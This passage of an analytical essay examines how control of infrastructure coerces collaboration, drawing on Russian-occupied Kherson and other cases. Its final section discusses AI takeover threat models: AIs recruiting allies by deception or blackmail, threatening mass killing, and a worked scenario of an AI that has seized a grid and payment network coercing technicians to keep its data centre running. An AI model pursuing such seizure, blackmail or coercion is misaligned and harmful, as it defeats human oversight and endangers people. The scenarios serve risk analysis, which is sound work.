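Soldiers also had to visit the providers in person. The owner of one company said they "put guns to their head", according to *Russia takes over Ukraine's internet in occupied territories*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Some providers wrecked their own equipment rather than hand it over. SkyNet's chief executive, Dmytro Gudz, kept his network running on the Russian connection. He said this had helped tens of thousands of citizens, though some of them accused him of using "enemy internet".

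Once traffic ran through Russia, the occupiers could read and filter it. They blocked Facebook, Instagram and Ukrainian news sites, then shut off the Ukrainian mobile networks. One expert quoted in CyberScoop's *Mixed results for Russia's aggressive Ukraine information war, experts say* (2022) thought the occupiers also wanted to stop residents from sending Ukrainian forces videos of Russian troops. If so, Russia was using its control of the network to prevent defection by making it harder to inform on its army.

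In early June unbranded SIM cards with Russian numbers went on sale in Kherson, and thousands of people queued for them. The sellers photographed each buyer's documents, so each sale linked a name and a face to a phone that Russia could track. Some buyers worried that Ukraine would accuse them of treason but were desperate to hear from their families, according to the Kyiv Independent's *People under Russian occupation cut off from internet, mobile connection*.

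### The rouble and the army behind it

The occupiers announced that Kherson would start changing to the rouble on 1 May. Three days later people were still using only the Ukrainian hryvnia, and Russian soldiers were exchanging their pay for it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia did not introduce rubles in Kherson Region on 1 May* (2022). On 23 May the occupiers made both currencies legal, at a rate of two roubles to the hryvnia. Saldo had claimed in April that pensioners in the region were already getting roubles, but one of the districts named in the report did not exist. He said on 11 June that the first rouble pensions in the city itself would arrive within days, according to *First pension payments in rubles to kick off in Kherson*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS. Pensioners only had to show their pension cards.

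Shopkeepers who refused to take roubles or register their businesses under Russian law risked a beating. Soldiers in Kherson region detained one such grocer for four days, beat him severely and gave him a month to comply.

By October the Ukrainian army was approaching, and residents of the occupied south were getting rid of their roubles. Ukrainska Pravda (2022) reported that in Kherson one hryvnia bought five roubles and petrol stations refused to take roubles. Its source was Ivan Fedorov, the mayor of occupied Melitopol, whom the Russians had abducted in March and later released. He had an interest in encouraging people to abandon the currency. But if he was right, the rouble fell as Kalyvas's credibility route would predict, losing most of its value while the occupiers were still paying pensions in it, because people no longer expected the Russian army to stay.

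### Passports as a condition of services

On 30 September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson. It then made access to one service after another depend on a Russian passport, which requires an oath of allegiance. The Yale Humanitarian Research Lab's *Forced Passportization in Russia-Occupied Areas of Ukraine* (2023) concluded from public sources that Russian laws and tactics made it impossible for people to survive in their homes without Russian citizenship. Those who refused it faced threats, limits on humanitarian aid and basic necessities, and possible detention or deportation.

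The UN's interviews show how this worked. Ukrainian banks and post offices had stopped operating in the occupied areas, so many pensioners could no longer collect Ukrainian pensions. Russia paid pensions through a Russian bank, Promsviazbank, which opened accounts only for people with Russian passports. A hospital in Zaporizhzhia region treated one woman in August 2022 but turned her away in December because she had no Russian passport. In Kherson region, a nurse's supervisor told her she would lose her job without one. The supervisor had to report every week on which staff had Russian passports.

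The rules have become stricter since then. On 1 January 2025, Russia stopped paying pensions to "foreigners", who now included Ukrainians without Russian citizenship. OHCHR reported that year that people who had recently left described life without Russian citizenship as nearly impossible. They had trouble getting medical care or a salary, selling a home, and paying for electricity. A decree gave people without a Russian passport until 10 September 2025 to get one or leave, according to 112.ua's *A Crisis in 2025*.

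Occupation authorities are now seizing homes too. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine: Russia Illegally Seizing Property in Occupied Areas* (2026) describes how officials declare a home "ownerless" if nobody has registered it under Russian law, and a court then gives it to the municipality. To contest this, owners need Russian citizenship and must generally appear in person, which is nearly impossible for most people who have fled.

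Russia's prime minister said in May 2023 that Russia had issued almost 1.5 million passports in the four regions since October 2022, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainians forced to become Russian citizens, research finds* (2023). In March 2025 the interior minister put the total at about 3.5 million. These figures come from a government that wants to show it is popular, and even accurate figures would not measure loyalty, because they would count people who needed a passport to get insulin along with people who had always wanted to be Russian. One man told the UN that officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, tortured him for several days and said they would bring him back if he didn't get a passport, so he got one. Young men who got passports also had to register with the Russian army, so some of them may have held out longer than their parents.

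The threat of losing services seems to have partly replaced arrests as a means of control. The UN recorded 634 arbitrary detentions between February and May 2022, but only 687 in total by the end of 2023. Russia may have needed fewer arrests once people were afraid and had pensions to lose. But the real decline may be smaller, because investigators learned much more about areas Ukraine recaptured in 2022 than about those still occupied.

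Soldiers made the pressure on services more effective by making it dangerous to use substitutes. Elsewhere, people found substitutes more freely, as when huge numbers of Iranians got round their government's filters and Gaza's power plant restarted on Egyptian fuel. In Kherson region, soldiers who found Ukrainian government and banking apps on a woman's phone threatened to rape her, then wiped the phone. In Zaporizhzhia region, they held a teacher for two days for giving online lessons from the Ukrainian curriculum. Just having a VPN could get someone into trouble. People still use VPNs to read the news, according to RSF's *In Russian-occupied Ukrainian territories, staying informed has become a clandestine act*, but they have to weigh each use against the risk of being searched.

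### Officials, police, teachers and informers

In *Occupation* (Hurst, 2025), the political scientist David Lewis estimates that more than half of the pre-war population fled and that most of those who remained were hostile to the occupiers. A few people collaborated openly. Lewis could not visit the area either, and relied on documents, social media and interviews with exiles.

The volunteers included politicians from pro-Russian parties and, according to Ukraine's security service, a former employee of a local bank who agreed to run a Russian bank in Kherson. Russia tried to win over others with promotions and higher pay. In the town of Hola Prystan, soldiers repeatedly offered a local official the job of the elected mayor, whom they had detained.

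When offers failed, the soldiers often turned to force. The UN documented that Russian forces had detained, tortured or otherwise mistreated 37 local officials, or threatened their families. One village head in Kherson region kept applying Ukrainian law. The Russians detained him twice, replaced him, then detained him a third time, when the FSB gave him electric shocks. After his release he hid indoors for 40 days, until Ukrainian troops arrived.

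A policewoman in Kharkiv region refused to work for the occupiers after a week of beatings and threats of execution. She gave in when they threatened to take her young son and showed her a document saying that a Russian family was ready to adopt him. In September 2022 the occupiers told schools to switch to the Russian curriculum. They offered teachers good salaries and new equipment. The UN found 13 cases in which the occupiers detained, mistreated or threatened school staff who refused.

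Russia could also bring in its own officials, so no single local official could stop the administration from working by refusing to cooperate. After the mayor of Enerhodar organised a protest, the occupiers replaced him first with a city councillor, then with a Russian serviceman, and finally with a nuclear worker from the Russian city of Smolensk. By the end of 2023 Russia had appointed 436 judges to the occupied regions, most of them from Russia. Bringing in so many outsiders suggests that few locals were both willing and qualified.

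Ordinary residents informed on one another. The occupiers set up websites for reporting "suspicious" people, and in July 2022 they began offering money for information in Kherson region. Several former detainees thought neighbours had reported them, sometimes because of a business rivalry or a private quarrel, though it was often impossible to be sure. A man in Zaporizhzhia region privately texted "Glory to Ukraine" to friends, and the next day soldiers stopped him and mentioned the message. A friend may have betrayed him, or the Russians may have intercepted the text. Either way, he had reason to stop trusting his friends, which would have made it harder for them to organise together.

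### Engineers who keep water and power running

A water engineer who refuses to work for an occupier leaves the neighbours without drinking water, whereas a mayor who refuses mainly makes life harder for the occupier. A woman in Kharkiv region told the UN that the occupiers had pressed her to keep working for a gas company, and that she agreed mainly so that her town would have heating in winter. Anyone who seizes a utility can count on some cooperation like hers, because many of the staff care about the people they supply. These workers knowingly help a system the occupier controls, but their cooperation is very weak evidence that they support the occupier.

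Such workers are also hard to replace. About 12,000 people worked at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant before the invasion, and Russia could not simply bring in its own staff because the plant's procedures differ greatly from those of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. The occupiers told workers to sign contracts with Rosatom or leave occupied territory, yet soldiers stopped some who tried to leave. The UN examined the cases of 13 detained employees, at least eight of whom had been tortured or otherwise mistreated. Another worker refused to cooperate and died after a beating in custody. Even though Russia controlled the whole plant, it still thought it needed violence to keep enough skilled people at work.

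### Prosecution and assassination

On 3 March 2022 the Ukrainian parliament made "collaboration activities" a crime under Article 111-1 of the criminal code. The law covers propaganda, teaching to Russian standards, handing over material resources and doing business "in cooperation with the aggressor state". The UN says it could apply to almost any job or business in the occupied areas. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

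By the end of 2023 prosecutors had opened 6,762 cases under this article. Courts had issued 1,010 verdicts, all but three of them guilty. The UN found 447 convictions for taking positions with the occupiers. In 143 of them, or 32 percent, the defendants had done work that the laws of war allow an occupier to demand, in fields such as water supply, rubbish collection and emergency services. Courts barred most of these people from public office without sending them to prison, but a court in Mykolaiv region sentenced a woman to six years for handing out pensions and social payments. One civil servant awaiting trial had kept the water running after Russian soldiers beat him and threatened to castrate and kill him. Ukraine also charged the policewoman whose son the Russians had threatened to take.

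The law may deter some people from working for Russia, as the worries in the SIM card queue suggest. But, like the guerrillas' suspicion in Tacloban, it can also push people towards the occupier, because those who have already worked for Russia have a reason to hope Ukraine never returns.

Some collaborators were killed before they could be tried. In June 2022 a car bomb in Kherson killed Dmytro Savluchenko, who ran the occupation administration's youth and sport department. That August, gunmen killed Oleksii Kovalov, a member of the Ukrainian parliament who had become Saldo's deputy. In October 2024 another car bomb killed Andrii Korotkyi, a security official at the Zaporizhzhia plant. Ukrainian military intelligence published a video of the explosion and called him a collaborator. Russia had far more soldiers near these men than Israel had near its informers in Gaza, but it could not protect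 everyone who openly worked for it.

### Kherson after the Russian withdrawal

In October 2022 Saldo's administration moved across the Dnipro River to the left bank, which Russia still holds. His deputy, Kirill Stremousov, said the administration was still paying officials and pensioners who had stayed in Kherson, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Occupation 'administration' of Ukraine's Kherson region evacuated to Dnipro's left bank* (2022). Ukrainian troops entered the city on 11 November, and crowds came out to greet them.

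The administration's authority in the city ended at once. Some residents with close links to the occupiers had left with them, fearing prosecution. The prison staff refused when the retreating army offered to take them along. The Russians had kept them at work by threatening to kill their families, and a colleague who objected was found dead a month after his arrest. The staff did not expect Ukraine to prosecute them, though it later charged at least seven with high treason. Their refusal is good evidence that fear had kept them at work, since people who had come to believe in Russia's cause would probably have left with the army.

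Both banks of the river had the same occupation government until the Russian army left the right bank. Cloudflare's *One year of war in Ukraine* (2023) tracked 15 internet networks in the region. Most had stopped sending traffic through Russia by 22 October 2022 and, after long outages, came back in early December, mainly through Ukrainian providers. On the left bank, where the soldiers stayed, the administration announced that it would end payments in hryvnias from 1 January 2023, and the pressure to take Russian passports continued.

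This comparison fits Kalyvas's argument well, but Russia lost its military presence and its control of services in Kherson within weeks of each other, so the comparison can't show how much each had contributed. Once Ukrainian troops and prosecutors arrived, anyone who still favoured Russia also had good reason to hide it. Kherson had never been a strongly pro-Russian city.

Russia could still hurt people in the city after it withdrew. Between the withdrawal and the end of 2023, shelling and rocket attacks killed 178 civilians there and injured 716, whereas the UN had recorded four civilian casualties in the city during the occupation. But the shelling did not bring back the rouble or any Russian-appointed officials. Ukraine's security service has reported arresting residents who secretly sent target locations to Russian forces across the river, so Russia still had a few helpers in the city.

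## Which routes to collaboration work without armed presence

Kherson alone is not enough to separate the effect of soldiers from that of control over services. Comparing all seven cases helps a little, because the nearest armed force was thousands of miles away in some and in the street in others.

| Case | Who held the infrastructure | Nearest armed force | Rival enforcer | Substitutes | What people gave |
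|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court; Canadian convoy | The American and Canadian governments, through banks and other firms | None near the court; police in Ottawa | None | Limited local banking, cash | Firms obeyed; no judge visibly did; some truckers may have |
| Deplatforming; shutdowns in Egypt, Syria and Iran | Technology companies; governments | None for the companies; police and soldiers for the governments | Armed opposition in Syria | Other platforms, VPNs, meeting in person | Obedience from Parler's managers and some Iranian critics |
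| Ransomware | Criminal gangs | None | Weak: a few bans on paying | Backups | Obedience: some victims paid |
| Iraqi and Venezuelan oil revenue | The United States | Troops in Iraq until September 2026; the navy and the threat of another raid in Venezuela | Militias in Iraq | Reserves, gold and smuggling in Iraq; very few in Venezuela | Obedience from leaders; active help from Iraqi central bankers |
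| Gaza, 2005–2023 | Israel, with the Palestinian Authority paying for electricity | Israeli forces at the border and in the air | Hamas, strong | Egyptian fuel | Limited concessions by Hamas; an unknown number of secret informers |
| Al-Shabaab in Mogadishu; the Taliban and phone towers | Private firms and governments, not the armed groups | Hidden gunmen and bombers | Weak governments | Few, apart from leaving | Obedience from businesses; some informing |
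| Southern Ukraine | Russia | Soldiers in the streets | Ukraine, through courts and assassinations | Few, and dangerous to use | Widespread obedience; active collaboration by a minority |

None of the seven cases offers good evidence that anyone's convictions changed. Somebody obeyed in every case, though often it was an intermediary that stood to lose business rather than the real target. Active collaboration came mostly from people within reach of gunmen or soldiers, or from people who wanted what the controller was paying, such as the hackers who work with ransomware gangs. Iraq's central bankers are the main exception, and many of them had their own reasons to help.

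These cases were chosen for contrast, not at random, so we can't use the number of successes among them to estimate how often such pressure works. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, identify a subtler problem in research on civil war. Kalyvas mostly treats control as settled before civilians decide whom to help, but armed groups choose and bargain over how much of a place to hold. In the paper's model, a group settles for partial control where it expects violence against civilians to work, and fights for the whole place where it expects to do better in battle. A simple comparison of places therefore exaggerates how much violence partial control causes. Something similar probably happens with infrastructure. Washington threatened Iraq's oil account because Iraq depended on it, so Iraq's response is a poor guide to how governments with other ways to get paid would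 respond.

### Monitoring and benefits

Of Kalyvas's seven routes to collaboration, monitoring was the one that control of infrastructure reproduced best, most clearly in Syria and occupied Ukraine. Kalyvas's original model assumed that an armed group learns who is helping its enemy mainly from local people who denounce their neighbours. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviewed later research that weakened this assumption. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, right-wing paramilitaries could pick out individuals in neighbourhoods that rebels nearly controlled, because they got their intelligence mainly from guerrillas who had defected. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which the researchers attributed to its vastly greater power.

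A strong enough actor can evidently learn a lot about people in territory it does not control. But the Colombian paramilitaries and the Israeli army also had armed men to act on what they learned, and surveillance like Syria's replaces collaborators instead of winning them over.

Benefits are also easy to deliver over a network, but their effect seems to depend on the rival. The American Economic Association's article *Development programs in war zones* (2025) describes a randomised trial in 500 Afghan villages, half of which got grants of up to $60,000 for projects such as irrigation and electricity. Violence fell and support for the government rose in eight interior districts, and these effects lasted four years. But violence increased in two districts near Pakistan.

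The researchers think the difference lay in where the insurgents came from. In the interior they were mostly locals who needed villagers for food, shelter and information. Near the border they were mostly outsiders who could retreat to Pakistan, so they were freer to attack the projects and intimidate the people who benefited. Two districts are a small sample, but *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency* (Sexton 2016) also found that American aid in Afghanistan could backfire. It reduced insurgent violence only in districts that pro-government forces already controlled, and increased it in contested ones. Cheap electricity might still win people over, but a rival who doesn't need their goodwill can make it dangerous to accept.

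### Selective and indiscriminate deprivation

Control of infrastructure can replace armed coercion to some extent, depending on whether the controller can spare those who comply. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, part of his 2006 book, Kalyvas proposes that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war. If an army shoots people whatever they do, obeying it brings no safety, and joining its enemy may bring some. In German-occupied Poland, members of the resistance often had better identity papers than people who stayed out of it, as well as an organisation that would try to get them out of prison.

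The bombing of South Vietnam is the closest military equivalent to cutting off services to a whole district, because it came from a distance and hit supporters and opponents alike. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that bombing civilians shifted control of hamlets towards the Vietcong. Dell and Querubin found a similar effect by comparing hamlets that had almost identical scores in the algorithm that helped to choose targets. The algorithm rounded its scores, which put some of these hamlets on different sides of a cut-off and exposed them to different amounts of bombing. More bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

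Blackouts kill far fewer people, so they may cause less of a backlash. In Gaza they angered people but shifted few votes to Hamas. Indiscriminate punishment also doesn't always fail. Kalyvas expects it to backfire only if the rival can offer protection. One researcher he cites thought that very heavy shelling had weakened the Vietcong, presumably because they could not protect anyone from it. Another study he reviewed suggests that the threat of random attack led some Vietnamese villagers to give the government information, which then let it target individuals.

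*One-Sided Violence* (Zhukov 2026) formalizes the argument about selectivity. In its model, λ is the share of a side's punishment that falls on people who help its enemy. Each civilian has a value θ, which is higher for someone more exposed to stray harm than to deliberate targeting, such as a family living beside a bridge that gets shelled. Harsher punishment makes a civilian cooperate more with the punisher if λ is greater than θ, and less if λ is smaller.

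Zhukov could not observe cooperation directly, so he measured how persistently one side used violence while the other held back, assuming that armed groups keep doing what they expect to work. In western Ukraine between 1944 and 1950, about 98% of Soviet violence in the typical district fell on civilians rather than insurgents. Soviet persistence was close to zero where the violence was least selective and highest where it was most selective. Government persistence rose with selectivity in 75% of 138 conflict periods across 51 countries, though the rise was statistically significant in only 38%, and no period showed a statistically significant fall.

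Governments in 16 of those periods kept up one-sided violence even where it was mostly indiscriminate. Zhukov explains this by their "outside options", such as foreign troops or oil money, which let an armed group do without local help. Such options let an actor keep going even when people hate it, but they are little help if its whole aim is to get people to collaborate.

Some services allow much finer targeting than others. A bank can freeze one account and a phone company can disconnect one critic, as Iran's authorities did, but a power station supplies everyone on the line unless the utility can switch off each home's meter remotely. Over-compliance can also extend a precise order to people it doesn't name. American firms cut off unlisted court employees, who may have been doing nothing they could stop. The Soviets' precision seems to have depended on people on the ground. Of the local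 conditions Zhukov tested, the number of village soviets, the lowest level of Soviet administration, made the biggest difference to persistence.

### Credibility, upbringing and reputation

A network controller can make its immediate threats credible by carrying them out within minutes. Kalyvas's credibility route also depends on persuading people that the controller will win, which is much harder. In both Kherson and Mogadishu, people seem to have judged who would last by watching the armies.

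Mechanical ascription, in which young people join the only armed group they have known, remains untested because it takes many years. Iran came closest to the monopoly of information that mechanical ascription requires, but even it could not stop people using VPNs. Kalyvas also stresses family ties. Once a village's sons are fighting for one side, their parents and siblings tend to support it, but a payment network has no local fighters whose families would support it.

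The reputation route could work in principle. If a rival treated everyone who used a certain bank or SIM card as a traitor, some of them might turn to whoever controlled that service for safety, as Ukrainians who had worked for the Russians had reason to turn to Russia. Those Ukrainians could leave with the Russian army, but the service's users would have nowhere to go if its controller held no territory.

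### Shielding

None of the controllers without an armed presence could protect a collaborator from a determined rival. The closest they could offer was secrecy, which makes punishment less likely but no milder. There is good evidence that secrecy can matter. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied the growth of Iraq's mobile network from 2004 to 2009. When a new tower brought coverage to an area, insurgent violence there fell by about 40% from its average level. Towers that only added capacity in areas that already had a signal had no such effect.

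One likely reason is that Iraqis could now report insurgents from home, without anyone seeing them talk to a soldier. Advertisements in Baghdad had promoted the tip line as a way to "fight the war in secret". But phones also let American forces track insurgents, and the study could not measure how much tips and tracking had each contributed.

Rivals can try to disrupt anonymous informing. According to *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*, insurgents in Basra tried to overwhelm a British hotline, and on some days made about 1,200 false calls for every five real tips. Even so, the real tips seem to have reduced some kinds of violence. Callers in both places were talking to an army that could send a patrol to the address they gave. If no patrol could come, informers would run much the same risk with much less to gain.

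### A decision rule

A simple rule shows how these pressures combine for one person. The rule is an illustration invented for this comparison, as are its numbers, and neither comes from a study. The person complies when

p × L × (1 − s) + B > q × M + c

On the left, p is the chance that the controller punishes a refusal, L is the loss from that punishment, s is the share of the loss that substitutes recover, and B is the reward for complying. On the right, q is the chance that the rival punishes collaboration, M is the size of that punishment, and c is the moral burden of helping.

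Suppose p is 0.9, L is $20,000, s is 0.5 and B is $3,000. The left side is then 0.9 × 20,000 × 0.5 + 3,000, or $12,000. Suppose the rival's punishment, perhaps a prison sentence, is as bad as losing $100,000. The table starts from these figures, with q at 0.05 from the second row onwards.

| Situation | Left side | q × M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival catches one collaborator in five | 12,000 | 20,000 | Refuses |
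| Rival catches one in twenty | 12,000 | 5,000 | Complies if c is below 7,000 |
| Substitutes recover 90% of the loss | 4,800 | 5,000 | Refuses |
| Controller notices only one refusal in ten | 4,000 | 5,000 | Refuses |
| Rival kills collaborators it catches, with death valued at 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 | Refuses |
| Rival kills, and the controller also kills one refuser in twenty | 62,000 | 50,000 | Complies if c is below 12,000 |

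A threat to life outweighs the other terms. A rival that kills collaborators needs to catch only a little over 1% of them to cancel out all $12,000 of the controller's pressure. A controller can match such a rival if it can kill too, as al-Shabaab can in Mogadishu. Otherwise, the controller has to keep collaborators' help so secret that q is close to zero.

The row about unnoticed refusals helps explain why obedience is easier to get than information, which people can withhold without the controller noticing. The rule also assumes that people who comply keep their service. If a blackout hits every home, people lose service even if they comply, so only the $3,000 reward remains on the left side of the rule.

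In the model by Kikuta and colleagues, a civilian who defects safely gains r, and one whom the armed group identifies and kills loses 1. Defection stops being worthwhile once the chance of being identified exceeds r/(1 + r), which is 20% if r is 0.25. The model considers only death, but if the penalty were a tenth as bad, the threshold by the same reasoning would be 0.25/(0.1 + 0.25), or about 71%. This also implies that a controller that can only take things away has to be much better at spotting defectors than one that can kill them.

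The rule probably oversimplifies substitutes by making pressure fall in a straight line as s rises. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that power over a country grows disproportionately as the controller nears a complete monopoly. A country that gets 95% of a vital input from one supplier has almost no alternative, whereas at 85% it has real options. They think Russia blunted the 2022 sanctions by developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after 2014. The same may be true of a household, since the first hour of generator power each day, enough to charge the phones, is worth more than the tenth.

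### Courts and police in the background

The strongest objection to treating infrastructure as a separate source of power is that it relies on force that is out of sight. American banks froze the judges' money because American courts can imprison people for breaking the order. Twitter can keep a banned user out partly because the law recognises its right to run its own servers, and police would arrest anyone who broke in to restore the user's access. Without courts and police, perhaps neither the banks nor Twitter could compel anyone.

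This is largely right about sanctions, but ransomware is hard to explain that way. The courts and police are on the victim's side, yet the gang still gets paid because only it has the decryption key. It must keep its servers and money out of reach of the police, which DarkSide failed to do after the Colonial Pipeline attack. A controller can therefore make a threat work without force of its own, but it remains vulnerable to anyone who can seize its equipment.

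Another reply is that losing heat, medicine or income is itself physical harm, so the contrast with violence is misleading. *Power and Leadership* (2018) argues that economic power becomes coercive when people lack adequate alternatives, so control of a vital good such as water can be coercive. A long power cut can kill someone on dialysis, so L in the decision rule could be as large as the value of a life.

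The reply is correct about the harm, but most people can survive a cut-off for days or weeks, which gives them time to find a generator or leave. The people it would kill soonest, such as hospital patients, are often not those whose help a controller most needs. Increasing L also leaves q and M unchanged. An officer at Erez could threaten a cancer patient's life or lift that threat, but he had no control over the firing squad in Gaza City.

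## What an AI in control of infrastructure could and could not do

Long before AI agents could do much on their own, writers were arguing that an AI could take power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of the best-known early examples. Three accounts from 2021 to 2023 discuss the human helpers an AI might need, at least at first, and suggest ways it might get them.

### Early arguments about machines and human helpers

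*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith thought a grid, a factory or a fleet of vehicles would be much easier for such a system to control if it ran without human labour. A system that still needed people might obtain their labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion, though he did not say which would work best. He stressed that seeking power is very different from getting and keeping it. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

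In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat people without being cleverer than them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Humans might still unplug the servers, so he imagined the AIs setting up a "headquarters" on property that human allies had bought or rented for them. The AIs might recruit these allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by sincerely promising to treat them better later. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. If they did, they could send the police, but Karnofsky thought the AIs might by then have enough weapons and allies to deter an attack. The AIs would then hold territory, so his scenario doesn't show that they could do without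 it.

In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI might bargain with governments. It could threaten to kill most of a country's population, or one particular leader, and offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind. Shulman compared it to the conquistadors, who were few but had better weapons and became a rallying point for people who hated Aztec rule. Most of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs were local, and the conquistadors gradually subjugated these allies too. The blog Astral Codex Ten used similar history to explain why people might let AIs in even if they saw the danger. A Native leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the other side would then have to make a deal with the French.

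These analogies apply less well to an AI that can only switch services off. The conquistadors fought beside their allies, and Shulman's AI can kill on a vast scale, so in both cases people are responding to armed force, as Kalyvas would expect.

On AI safety forums, some writers have suggested that people would help an AI without being threatened. One said that anyone living under an oppressive regime might reasonably side with the AI, because it might keep its promises better than humans do. Another replied that a ruthless AI would make the same promises while it was weak, and that nobody could tell it apart from a trustworthy one. A half-serious essay described "believers" who would help an AI companion out of love, whatever its goals. In the decision rule, c is negative for these people, because helping is a pleasure to them rather than a moral burden. Nobody knows how many there would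 be, or whether any would have the skills needed for work such as repairing a transformer.

### Newer arguments about dependence and trade

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. It argues that states look after their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and ran the security forces, every government could be in the same position, even if elections and courts still formally existed.

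An armed group courts or threatens villagers because it needs their collaboration, but a ruler with enough machines might not need it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Some experts also expect much less drastic change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "replacement doctrine" for a group of views in which AI will take over many jobs but people will keep taking part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

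Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when an AI that doesn't care about people would still trade with them. In his basic model, the AI wants zinc that people own. It gains E if it buys the zinc, gains S if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, and loses P if it is punished, where S > E > −P. After a theft, people can either accept harm H or, at cost C, take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as limiting the AI's electricity. They have reason to punish the theft only if C is less than H. If the AI expects them to do so, it buys the zinc.

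An AI that ran the grid could make C very large, because punishing it might black out a region. People could still switch it off, but the AI might doubt that they would. Thompson also considers AIs too strong to punish. If people can flee to a rival AI, each AI has a reason to limit what it takes. If they can't, a patient AI still does better by taking part of what they produce each year than by ruining them. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity may have to compensate people in advance, since they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But the arguments about patience and advance compensation work only while people produce something the AI wants.

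### What AI agents can reach in 2026

AI agents can already spend money. In 2025 Visa, Mastercard and Google all announced ways for agents to pay for things on a customer's behalf. But an agent using such a system is only a customer of the payment network and can't freeze anyone's account. Utilities and phone companies use AI for jobs like forecasting demand. This may influence engineers, but it does not let the software decide whose service to cut off.

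Agents can also hire people. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents find people to do physical tasks, opened in February 2026. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). An agent can post a task and pay for it through the site without a person's involvement. Registering takes little effort, so the figure is a better measure of people's willingness to consider working for an AI than of how much work they have done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey published in September, notes that early research on RentAHuman found both real use by software and several kinds of abuse. It adds that nobody can generalise from one new platform.

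An AI might also try to take more control than its owners had given it. Carlsmith thought that skill at hacking would make it easier for an AI to seize automated infrastructure. But breaking in would not guarantee lasting control, because the owners of a hacked system can usually disconnect it, change the passwords and restore it from a backup. An AI that tried to run a grid for a month against the grid owners' wishes would have to stop engineers from doing any of this and from operating the equipment by hand.

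### Workers who take orders from an app

Millions of drivers and couriers already work under software that assigns their jobs, sets their pay and can lock them out. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, describes how Uber's app in the United States hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the trip. Drivers who turned down too many trips or cancelled unprofitable ones risked losing their accounts. In London, according to the UK Supreme Court's 2021 judgment in *Uber v Aslam*, the app warned drivers who accepted too few requests and then logged them off for ten minutes.

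Most drivers put up with this, so people will obey a program that controls their income, even without an armed guard present. But drivers also look for ways around the program. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at an airport near Washington were switching off their apps at the same moment so that the software would detect a shortage and raise fares.

Driving for Uber is legal, however, and drivers don't risk being shot for accepting a trip. They can trust that their pay will arrive partly because they can take the company to court, which is how the British drivers won the right to a minimum wage. They can also leave for a rival app or another job, which limits how badly the company can treat them but also makes them more willing to sign up. An AI that had illegally seized a payment network could copy the app's rewards and penalties, but its workers would have no court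 to turn to and might face prison for taking the job.

### Keeping one data centre running

Suppose an AI has taken over a payment network and a regional electricity grid. The AI runs in a data centre in the same region and needs 40 technicians to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. It offers them high pay to come to work and threatens to cut off their bank accounts and home electricity if they don't. The government has ordered them to stay away.

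Under the decision rule, a technician complies if p × L × (1 − s) + B > q × M + c. The AI would notice almost at once if someone stopped turning up, so let p, the chance of punishment for refusing, be 0.95. Losing power and money costs the technician $20,000 (L), but substitutes recover 40% of that (s = 0.4), since relatives can lend cash, a generator can run the fridge, and the family can move to a region with another grid. The threat is then worth 0.95 × $20,000 × 0.6, or $11,400. The AI also offers a reward B of $10,000 for a month's work, which brings the left side to $21,400.

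The government can punish people who help the AI, with a penalty M equivalent to losing $100,000. The chance that a helper is punished, q, starts at 0.8 because a data centre has a fixed address and police can easily catch people at the gate. All these figures are invented.

| Situation | Left side | q × M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police wait at the gate | 21,400 | 80,000 | Refuses |
| The AI raises the reward to $75,000 | 86,400 | 80,000 | Complies if c is below 6,400 |
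| The government holds the police back, so q is 0.1 | 21,400 | 10,000 | Complies if c is below 11,400 |
| As above, but technicians see only one chance in four that the AI will last long enough to carry out its threats and promises | 5,350 | 10,000 | Refuses |

An AI that ran a payment network could credit a technician's account with any sum, and very high pay could in principle make up for the risk of arrest. But the money would be worth only what shops would give for it, and the government could declare the balance void. In Kherson, the rouble reportedly lost most of its value once people expected the Russian army to leave.

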